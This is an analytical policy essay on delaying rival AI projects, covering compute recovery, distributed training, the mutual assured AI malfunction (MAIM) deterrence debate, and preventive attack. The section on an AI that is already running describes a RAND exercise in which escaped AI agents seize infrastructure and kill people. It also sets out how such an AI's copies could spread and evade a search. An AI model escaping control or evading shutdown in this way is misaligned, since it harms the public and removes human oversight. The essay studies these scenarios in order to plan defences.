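The largest uncertainty is what happens to *g* if AI takes over AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a chance of about 15% that methods would then improve 100,000-fold in a year. At that rate, a project would recover from a 90% loss in about ten weeks, even without new chips. The paper also summarizes an argument that the speed-up could be limited because millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. But if the gains came anywhere near that fast, an attack that would once have delayed a project by two years might delay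 it by only a few months.

### Training spread over distant sites

A project that expects attacks can reduce *f* by distributing its training across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes projects in which one organization coordinates several sites from those in which many contributors pool their computers. A state would probably choose the first arrangement.

Companies already split training across locations to some extent. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across many sites, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data center buildings. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. These examples show that the basic technique works, but not that a frontier run could continue across dozens of distant sites under attack.

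Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would process part of every batch of data, then combine its results with the others'. Processing a batch would take about five seconds, and combining the results about a quarter of a second, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and the network equipment would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

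Companies still prefer single sites where they can get enough power, because sites far apart need more permits and more complicated engineering. The links between sites can also fail. A state that feared attack might accept those problems. If it had 23 equal sites and lost one, it would lose about 4% of its compute, and at *g* = 3 it would recover in about two weeks. An attacker would have to destroy 21 sites to eliminate more than 90% of the compute. But each site would need hundreds of megawatts, so satellites could find all of them.

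Software that tolerates failures makes dispersal more useful. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model matched conventionally trained models on benchmarks. In simulations, the method also kept doing useful work as more hardware failed, while the output of other methods collapsed. Google DeepMind designed the method for ordinary breakdowns, but it should also help a project continue after losing a site. The connections were over a million times slower than those in Epoch AI's plan, but the model was also 6,000 times smaller, so the experiment doesn't show that a frontier run could manage with such slow links.

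Smaller sites would be harder to find but also less efficient. A simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that training across many small sites over consumer-grade internet connections is feasible, but that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Efficiency falls steeply for larger runs, partly because separate copies of the model drift apart as they learn from different data. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times as many operations as that 10²⁵ run. A developer that relied entirely on small sites would therefore probably have to settle for a model well behind the frontier.

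Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts and requiring owners to register clusters by memory as well as speed. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think the danger to regulation is overstated. In Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only around a dozen companies own the relevant data centers, however many sites they use. This is much more reassuring for a government regulating its own companies than for one trying to stop a rival state, which can order its companies to keep quiet.

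Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* argues that developers who train models on computers pooled over the internet probably won't gather a frontier amount of compute this decade, although such training is growing about 20-fold a year. Their main difficulty is getting enough chips, and a government with a large national stock of them has already partly solved that problem.

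### Borrowed models and better methods

If attackers destroyed all of a project's weights, the project could also recover by downloading an open model that someone else had trained and continuing from there. As long as developers keep publishing models as strong as DeepSeek V4 Pro, any project with enough chips to run and improve them has a fallback less than a year behind the frontier.

Delaney argues that a country able to steal weights well into an intelligence recursion might never fall far behind. He adds that China's shortage of compute could still keep it from competing with the same model. If China had a seventh as many chips, it could run only about a seventh as many copies. Stolen weights can therefore make up for a lost training run, but a country still needs chips to run the model.

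More efficient methods reduce the need for chips. DeepSeek V3 was the best open base model of its time, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that it used a tenth as much compute as the next best, Llama 3. DeepSeek published a paper explaining three of the techniques behind this saving, so any project could use them, including one under an embargo.

Distillation can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. But the larger model has to exist first, and distillation alone doesn't make the smaller model better than the larger one.

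A follower can recover from a setback more easily than the leader can. If China falls a year behind, it can learn from existing American models. If an attack destroys the most advanced American project, there may be no better model to copy. That project could get help from other American companies, whose models are probably only months behind, but it would have to repeat the last steps itself.

### The measures compared

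The delays below are rough estimates. For measures that remove a known share of compute, they come from the formula with *g* between 3 and 10. The others are based on observed gaps or on analysts' judgments.

| Measure | What it removes | Likely delay | How the project recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Secrecy | None by itself | Hides or disperses its work |
| Location checks on chips | Part of the smuggled supply | At most two to four months | Rents abroad or uses chips without checks |
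| Expiring chip licenses | Use of the licensed chips | Four to eight months if they are half the stock | Moves to unlocked chips or defeats the locks |
| Refusal to sell chips | New foreign supply | A lasting lag, about seven months for China now | Smuggles, makes its own chips, improves its methods |
| Refusal to rent out computing | Access to chips abroad | Probably a few months | Uses intermediaries or chips at home |
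| Covert cyber sabotage | Training progress, or trust in the model | Days to months | Finds the fault and returns to a saved version |
| Open cyberattack | Use of a site | Days to weeks if the hardware survives | Restarts or moves elsewhere |
| Strike on one large site | About 4% of China's compute | One or two weeks, or far longer if the project has no other site | Takes chips from other users |
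| Strikes on most sites | 90% of a country's compute | One to two years, or longer if buildings are the obstacle | Rebuilds in smaller or buried sites |
| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Electricity and electronics over a wide area | Years, in Delaney's view | Repairs the power grid, then its data centers |
| Embargo, repeated damage and limits on research together | Growth | A halt while all three work | Starts growing again when any of them fails |

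Ending all smuggling and foreign rentals would eventually deprive China of about as much compute as the loss of a dozen sites the size of Horinger, and Washington could try this without starting a war.

The measures also affect each other. The delays from successive losses of compute add up, so losing half and then 90% of the rest delays a project by 2.7 years at *g* = 3. An embargo is more useful to an attacker because it slows the recovery from every loss. If it reduces *g* from 10 to 3, it roughly doubles the delay that any later strike would cause. A government considering force therefore has a reason to restrict chips first, which also gives the target a reason to see an embargo as preparation for an attack.

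### An AI that is already running

All these measures target people who are trying to build an AI system. They would be much less useful against a system that had escaped human control and was running in many copies. Its training would be over, and destroying the data center where it was trained would leave the copies elsewhere running.

The formula also shows why an incomplete response would fail, although the delay might now be days instead of years. If the surviving copies doubled every day, destroying 99% would gain about a week, and destroying 99.9% would gain ten days. The AI could spread only to computers able to run it, so if it needed large servers with advanced chips, good records of where those chips were would make the search easier. Smaller versions that ran on ordinary machines would be much harder to find.

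*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise that began in the spring of 2025 and tested how officials might respond. In each run, 11 to 14 participants, including analysts and current and former officials, played the senior members of the US National Security Council.

In the first round, an unexplained cyberattack took over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption around the world. A week later in the game, participants learned that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading through digital systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

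In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They questioned whether a nationwide shutdown was feasible. A targeted shutdown required a list of vulnerable systems, which they didn't have, and cooperation from the companies, some of them foreign, that owned or made those systems. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines because an AI might already control the software. In two runs, participants also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

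Participants were also unsure how much the shutdowns might disrupt the economy and everyday life. They asked for estimates, but nobody could provide them. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know which would work.

The exercise shows what experienced people would look for in a crisis and fail to find. It doesn't test whether a shutdown would succeed, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI had spread.

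A companion study considers the most extreme options in more detail. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks for measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He examines three:

- **Nuclear explosions at high altitude.** Their electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and power grids, but its effect on computers inside buildings is highly uncertain. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. People might also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI, while the AI returned from backups.
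- **A global internet shutdown.** The internet has no single switch, and Washington would need control over organizations in many countries. A shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industry. At best it would stop the AI from spreading, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet themselves.
- **Other AI systems.** Programs could compete with the escaped AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative. The hunters might have whole data centers at their disposal while the escaped AI had to steal its computing power. But if people restricted the hunters enough to keep them under control, they might be too weak to win, and if not, they could become a second danger.

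Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world. He recommends planning joint responses before a crisis and, above all, preventing one. His doubts about electromagnetic pulses make Delaney's estimate of a years-long delay less certain, although both expect serious damage to the power grid.

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which he thinks would probably be better if people could identify the target. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI whose copies have already escaped in large numbers. If it were still running only at a few known sites, their operators could shut it down.

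Those sites might be in China, and participants in all four RAND runs considered cooperation with Beijing vital. They wanted a private channel to the Chinese government in place before any crisis. They also noticed that a Chinese attack might call for preparing for war around Taiwan, which is nearly the opposite of the right response to an escaped AI. Earlier sabotage would make it harder to choose between the two responses. If the United States had secretly damaged Chinese data centers over the previous year, Beijing would have good reason to doubt an American warning that an AI had caused the latest failures.

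## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the deterrence argument, premise by premise

A government that can only delay a rival's AI project might still stop it by persuading the rival not to try. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to do this, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, any state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

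*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival could control it. Those states would therefore disable the rival's project while they still could, and a government that foresaw this would hold back.

### What the proposal claims

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI superpowers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction, because frontier projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and recommends that they keep it that way. It compares this recommendation to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

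A defender of the paper, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, describes how states could preserve vulnerability. They might agree to keep their compute centralized even if better methods made this unnecessary, disclose how much they have, and avoid fortifying it. A state could also impose some of these conditions without an agreement, for instance by threatening to sabotage a rival that began building a large underground data center.

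The description could be correct even if deterrence fails. Two countries may each be able to wreck the other's project and still race, each hoping to finish first. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay promoting the proposal, is more cautious than the paper and says that MAIM "will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Barnett and Scher also think such a regime may be the default, and note that it might work without any attacks if the threat led countries to police themselves.

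Hendrycks and Khoja gave the fullest reply to critics in September 2025, in an essay that Khoja thinks "perhaps does a better job" than the original paper. By their modest standard, MAIM succeeds if it holds off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system of deterrence that they can verify.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney turns the description into a chain of three premises and estimates how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold. For simplicity, he assumes the United States leads and China attacks, though the roles could be reversed.

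1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will act against American AI projects to prevent it (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

He counts the second premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%.

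| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17% is the most alarming figure in the table. It covers the cases in which a damaging attack fails to settle anything. It isn't the probability of a world war, because Washington could refuse to back down without escalating that far.

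Delaney calls the premises "largely independent". Multiplying his figures doesn't require independence, since the second and third are already conditional on the earlier premises. But he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so his 60% for the second premise has to reflect Beijing's guess about the third. An American promise of massive retaliation could therefore lower both figures. If each fell to 40%, the result would drop from 25% to 11%.

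The calculation is also hard to apply if deterrence works perfectly. If Washington foresaw a damaging attack and never started to race, China would have no reason to attack, and there would be no six-month delay from sabotage to observe. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

### Would China expect to be disempowered?

Delaney uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party has lost power entirely or that China is no longer a great power. That outcome depends on the gap between the two countries' abilities, so America reaching superintelligence a week earlier wouldn't be enough by itself. But intelligence recursion could widen a small gap quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's Sam Altman on the prospect of doing a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress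 at the old rate.

China's nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that it would be disempowered. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize them all. China can isolate its command systems from outside networks, and an attack on the launchers with tiny drones would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the leading country's advantage wouldn't depend on any one weapon, because it could keep developing and fielding new ones faster than its rivals. Their argument is more persuasive over several years than over the first few months, but a Chinese leader might not be much reassured by being safe only at first.

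It is less clear that Chinese leaders see the danger this way. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

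One reader who commented on Delaney's article would raise his 70% estimate to 90%, expecting AI that can hack or help make biological weapons to alarm Beijing well before superintelligence does. Another would lower it, because they think aging party officials would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology executives could always assure the officials that China was only a little behind. That assurance would be true for now, which supports the second reader's view.

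Delaney's review draws on the original paper, the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, and critics at three American organizations. These sources provide little evidence for a numerical estimate of what the Chinese leadership will believe, as the spread in his readers' estimates suggests.

### Would China attack?

If Chinese leaders did expect to be disempowered, they would have trouble trusting any American promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce it once the United States had a decisive advantage. Delaney considers a technical commitment, in which American developers would train their AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any successor AI that lacked the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint.

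Fear of escalation is the main reason to expect China to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be riskier still. According to Delaney, China apparently can't hit the United States with a missile that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A conventional attack on a data center could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

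Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security agencies need little persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are part of their normal work even when the stakes are low. This is good reason to expect some sabotage, but Delaney's test requires six months of delay, and a developer can often recover from a cyberattack much sooner. The reader who raised the first estimate to 90% makes a similar distinction, putting the chance of low-level attacks at about 95% and of direct strikes at about 20%. China is therefore most likely to use low-level attacks, which are also the least likely to cause a six-month delay.

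Delaney thinks attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Would the United States back down?

Delaney expects most Americans to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. A settlement that left both countries strong would also meet most American goals. China could make a slowdown easier for the United States to accept by limiting its own AI development in return, and it would probably agree to do so if it was frightened enough to attack. American leaders might even present the slowdown as a safety measure they chose themselves.

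On the other hand, they might have little need to give in if their projects could continue underground or across many sites. Delaney replies that compute is still centralized enough to attack, and that protecting it would give China time to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that opponents could portray a negotiated slowdown as surrender to blackmail, even if it was sensible.

One of his readers suggests that sabotage would give American hawks an outlet, because they could call for covert attacks on Chinese projects instead of a wider war. This would make a world war less likely, but it would not amount to backing down. It would be closer to the exercises that David Abecassis of MIRI describes, in which both countries kept sabotaging each other and kept advancing.

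A bargain between the United States and China might not satisfy Russia either. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it can't compete. It also has little AI development to give up in exchange. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

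### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis assesses MAIM using general deterrence theory, drawing partly on earlier work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. He lists seven conditions for a successful threat and finds most of them doubtful in this case.

| Condition | Abecassis's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| The rival can't reach its goal without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because AI improves in small, general steps |
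| The threatening state can monitor the line | Unlikely without the rival's cooperation |
| It can communicate the line clearly | Not with the lines proposed so far |
| It is able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays |
| It is willing to carry out the threat | Uncertain, especially for open attacks |
| The harm threatened outweighs the rival's gain | Doubtful, because the gain could be world dominance |
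| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, since leaders may be cautious, ambitious or afraid |

His example of a better case is the American effort to deter an invasion of Taiwan. Washington deliberately leaves its response vague, but everyone understands that a large-scale attack would cross the line. A fleet crossing the strait is also hard to miss, while no moment in an AI project is as obvious.

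### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for a red line is intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks writes that he expects a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. The choice makes sense, because recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become a decisive one. This red line would also let developers use AI as a research assistant.

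Abecassis objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could draw the line. Under MAIM, states would tolerate AI agents that write software on their own, but he thinks it could be a very short step from there to a decisive weapon, such as one that disables a nuclear arsenal. A rival would need extremely detailed intelligence and would have to react almost at once. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would make this easier, but the rival still could not safely spend most of that time confirming its suspicions.

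A developer could also approach the line of fully autonomous research in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then moves 1 / (1 − *s*) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times when it does 90%, and 100 times when it does 99%. A company could gain much of this speed without formally crossing the line by keeping a few people to approve experiments. A foreign intelligence service would also struggle to tell 90% from 99%.

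An earlier line might forbid models with certain abilities. The paper's appendix lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. But a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Abecassis notes that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they can extend its abilities after training. A rule broad enough to cover all these cases would forbid much of the frontier development that MAIM is supposed to permit.

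Abecassis would instead draw the line at things outsiders can monitor, such as advanced chip production or the concentration of compute in data centers. He accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also affect the United States and China unequally. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site would not affect Huawei's Horinger data center, but the United States would have to shrink Colossus 2, which is about 14 times as large. A Chinese threat to enforce such a limit would be unlikely to make the United States accept it.

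Better monitoring might make a later line workable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. Abecassis calls this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but gets them only if the threat already works. The state could avoid this problem by making threats unrelated to dangerous AI, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

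Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with each country's own spies and saboteurs and develop into international verification. This weakens the objection, because poor intelligence is better than none. A state that can see a huge data center could demand to know its purpose without first proving that a recursion is under way inside. But the first demands would rest on the weakest evidence, so mistakes would be most likely then.

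Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. Rivals don't know how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet none has taken down the US power grid. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". But they think a threat triggered by "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone.

Uncertainty about whether a rival has crossed the line is a bigger problem for MAIM than vagueness about where the line is. The power grid example shows that a state can deter a rival without saying exactly how much is too much, but both sides would know if the grid went down, and the attacker would know that it had attacked. An AI developer could cross a vague line during its ordinary work, possibly without either government noticing until later. A court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence, whereas a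 government under MAIM would have to judge secret research for itself and act before the research was finished.

Mazarr offers a different reason to worry less about red lines. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country absolute dominance. If he is right, the line is hard to draw partly because crossing it is less dangerous. MAIM works best when progress is slow enough for rivals to respond but too fast for all of them to keep up. If they could all keep up, they would have no reason to attack.

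### When sabotage only delays

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond that failure. MAIM begins as denial, since a saboteur threatens to ruin the project itself. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to cause escalation, provided it is believable. But if sabotage can only delay superintelligence, a state that believes its survival is at stake may accept the delay and carry on.

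Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a harder problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published about a week after the proposal. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state is about as badly off if it gives up a project as if it loses the project to sabotage. It ends up without the project either way, so it might as well try to complete it.

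*Against racing to AGI* uses a simple game, with the payoffs below, to represent the view that states should race, a view the paper disputes. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without sabotage, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Suppose that a country that holds back always sabotages a rival that races alone, and succeeds with probability *q*. If a sabotaged country ends up with 1, having wasted its investment and provoked a conflict, racing alone is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. If both hold back, each gets 3, so the threat deters a country from racing alone if *q* is above one-third.

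The result depends heavily on the stakes. If sole possession of superintelligence were worth 100 instead of 4, the threat would work only if sabotage succeeded more than 98% of the time. If a sabotaged country ended up with 3, the same as one that held back, racing would be the better choice whenever sabotage had any chance of failing, which illustrates the RAND objection.

*Against racing to AGI* doesn't model sabotage. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player gains by changing alone, but this is too strong as a general claim. With the original payoffs and *q* above one-third, mutual restraint is an equilibrium in this game, as long as each country would really carry out its threat. If a successful saboteur gets a payoff of 3, mutual racing is also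 an equilibrium when *q* is below two-thirds, so two countries that already distrust each other could remain stuck in a race.

The RAND objection is weaker if a state loses less by stopping short of recursion than by being attacked. A state that stops short can keep its data centers and its ordinary AI, while one that provokes an attack may lose them. Hendrycks and Khoja also think threats can be useful even if they don't stop the rival altogether. If a state directs its threats at especially risky methods, its rival may choose safer ones.

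A delay can also matter more than Abecassis allows. An American project that aims at dominance has to stay ahead, and a six-month delay would erase most of a seven-month lead. But if both countries delay each other equally, the leader keeps its lead. And if the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, a delay doesn't remove that danger.

If a state can't make a rival's AI project likely enough to fail, it would have to threaten something worse than the project's failure. Abecassis argues that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader hostilities, the top rung of its escalation ladder, which would turn it into deterrence by punishment and make escalation much harder to control. The rival might also find a larger threat less credible, because carrying it out would expose the attacker to retaliation.

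Mazarr repeats another RAND argument about credibility, which is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Fewer sites matter for the largest training runs, so an attacker could cause a real delay by hitting only those. But deterrence by denial requires a guarantee that the project would fail, and the attacker couldn't give one.

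An unreliable threat could still work if leaders are cautious. Abecassis acknowledges that leaders often avoid risks even when the average payoff favors taking them. The prospect of losing a huge investment and starting a war might deter a cautious government, though a frightened one could race harder instead.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Under MAD a state retaliates after being attacked, whereas under MAIM it responds to a rival's research project by trying to disable it. The original paper blurs this difference when its conclusion refers to a "retaliatory response".

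Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly call MAIM preemption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. But an attack on a project still years from superintelligence would be preventive, since the danger wouldn't yet be imminent.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find each of them missing or uncertain under MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard, and they are right about some of the features. China could sabotage an American AI project even if its own project would not survive an attack, and sabotage can discourage a developer that never learns who was responsible.

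Several of the other features matter for any kind of deterrence, whether or not it resembles MAD. A government has to see the dangerous project, recognize when to act and have a good chance of succeeding. The reply therefore doesn't answer Wildeford and Delaney's objections about visibility, red lines and effectiveness. Abecassis reaches similar doubts through his seven conditions, without using the nuclear comparison.

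*Against racing to AGI* argues that few governments yet understand or accept MAIM, and that the main powers have to believe in it already for it to work. Otherwise a state may race because it doesn't expect an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms adapt to strategic facts, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms might adapt again, but today training AI is a normal, legal business and bombing a data center is not. One of the first attacks could come before the other side understood the rule it had broken.

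Mazarr's more fundamental objection is that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is built around striking first. A government under MAD could wait to see whether an alarm was false and still retaliate if the attack was real, but under MAIM a government that waits may lose its only chance to act, especially if a finished superintelligence could block later attacks. Mazarr quotes Rehman and his RAND colleagues, who feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

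Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence. That is a fair defense of MAIM as a description, but a weaker defense of it as a recommendation. The 1972 missile treaty limited defenses so that each side could retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. Limiting the defenses of AI projects would instead help the side that struck first, so the parallel with the treaty works against the proposal.

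### Whether states should want it

None of this settles whether MAIM would be better than the alternatives. Delaney compares a MAIM standoff that escalates to nuclear war, one that leads to a joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. The slowdown is valuable mainly because it gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe.

Suppose that a safe future led by the United States is worth 1 and any disaster is worth 0. Let *r* be the chance of making superintelligence safe in a race, *m* the chance with the extra time, *v* the value of a safe future shared with China, and *w* the chance that MAIM ends in nuclear war. MAIM is then better than racing if

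(1 − *w*) × *m* × *v* > *r*

If the extra time raised the chance of success from 40% to 70% and the shared future was worth 0.8, MAIM would be the better choice as long as the risk of war stayed below about 29%. If the shared future was worth only 0.6, the limit would fall to about 5%. People who agree on every fact about sabotage could therefore reach opposite conclusions about MAIM because they value the shared future differently. The calculation favors racing by assuming that a race can't cause a war. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that both courses would raise the risk of nuclear escalation and doesn't say which would raise it more.

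The same paper questions how much the extra time would help. Rivals under MAIM might train their AI systems to prevail over each other, which could encourage those systems to seek power and make them harder to control. The paper adds that nations would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so how much danger MAIM would add is uncertain.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI and protect its society against attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, which is nearly the reverse of keeping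 it vulnerable.

Mazarr's plan would remove much of the reason to strike first, but it depends on his forecast of gradual progress. He accepts that a single, profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how both governments behave. China would then have to choose between its promise not to attack and what it saw as its survival. Such a promise would also leave each country with fewer ways to stop the other from building an AI that neither could control.

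## The pressure to attack early, and what exercises show

A state may be strong enough to fight today but expect a rival to dominate it in a few years. Its leaders might then prefer a war now, while they can still win or at least survive it, to a peace that ends in submission. This is the logic of preventive attack, and it applies to AI if leaders believe a rival's project could permanently settle the balance of power.

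War harms both sides, so the two governments should in principle be able to agree on a settlement that both prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that they may fail when power is shifting between them, because nobody can hold the rising state to its promises once it is stronger. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, because the state that had it might never face an equal again.

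### When attacking looks better than waiting

Let *p* be the chance that the rival, if left alone, comes to dominate the state, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *s* be the share of that danger that an attack would remove, and *C* the expected cost of the attack itself, including retaliation. Waiting costs *pL* on average. Attacking costs *C* plus the danger that remains, (1 − *s*)*pL*. Attacking is therefore the better choice if

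*C* < *s* × *p* × *L*

Suppose leaders think domination would be as bad as a general war. If they put the chance of domination at 30% and expect missile strikes to halve it, then, ignoring other downsides, they would attack only if they saw less than a 15% chance of starting a general war. If the strikes would merely delay the project, they might remove only 5% of that 30% risk, and the limit would fall to 1.5%.

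A mild attack can pass this test when a severe one fails. With the same figures, strikes with a 20% risk of war would not be worthwhile, but cyber sabotage with a 1% risk would be, even if it removed only 5% of the danger. Even a government that feels seriously threatened may therefore stop at sabotage.

| What leaders believe | What it changes | Pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring lasting dominance | Raises *p* and *L* | Rises |
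| They can catch up or steal the model | Lowers *p* | Falls |
| The project has few sites, all known | Raises *s* | Rises |
| The rival would recover quickly | Lowers *s* | Falls |
| The rival would retaliate hard | Raises *C* | Falls |
| War with the rival is coming anyway | Lowers *C*, since peace is already lost | Rises |

A large military lead doesn't automatically produce the loss *L*. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let the United States achieve its aims against any opponent, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with negligible harm to itself. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, it might still leave China alone because a confrontation would disrupt trade, divert resources from rapid growth at home and perhaps put American cities at risk.

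The inequality also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more, which a government usually has. Suppose the project can't succeed within a year, and by then the government will know for certain whether it is dangerous. If *C* is 10 and the other figures stay the same, waiting is better if a later attack would still remove more than about 27% of the danger, compared with 50% today. Leaders are under the most pressure to attack early when they think they are losing their chance to stop the project, as they might if a rival starts moving its data centers underground.

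RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the geopolitical risks of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), draws on past shifts of power and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

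### RAND's study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They assume rapid progress and ask how it would affect international stability. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes their four variables in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*): the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well the available preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable.

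Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think war is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

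More surprisingly, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the version of the study that RAND published, finds that countries are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One possible reason, based on the inequality, is that a country that already had AGI might use it to find targets and blunt retaliation, which would raise *s* and lower *C*. A country without it would have to attack a rival that was already growing stronger. But the leader has less to lose by waiting, since a second country with AGI might only restore the balance.

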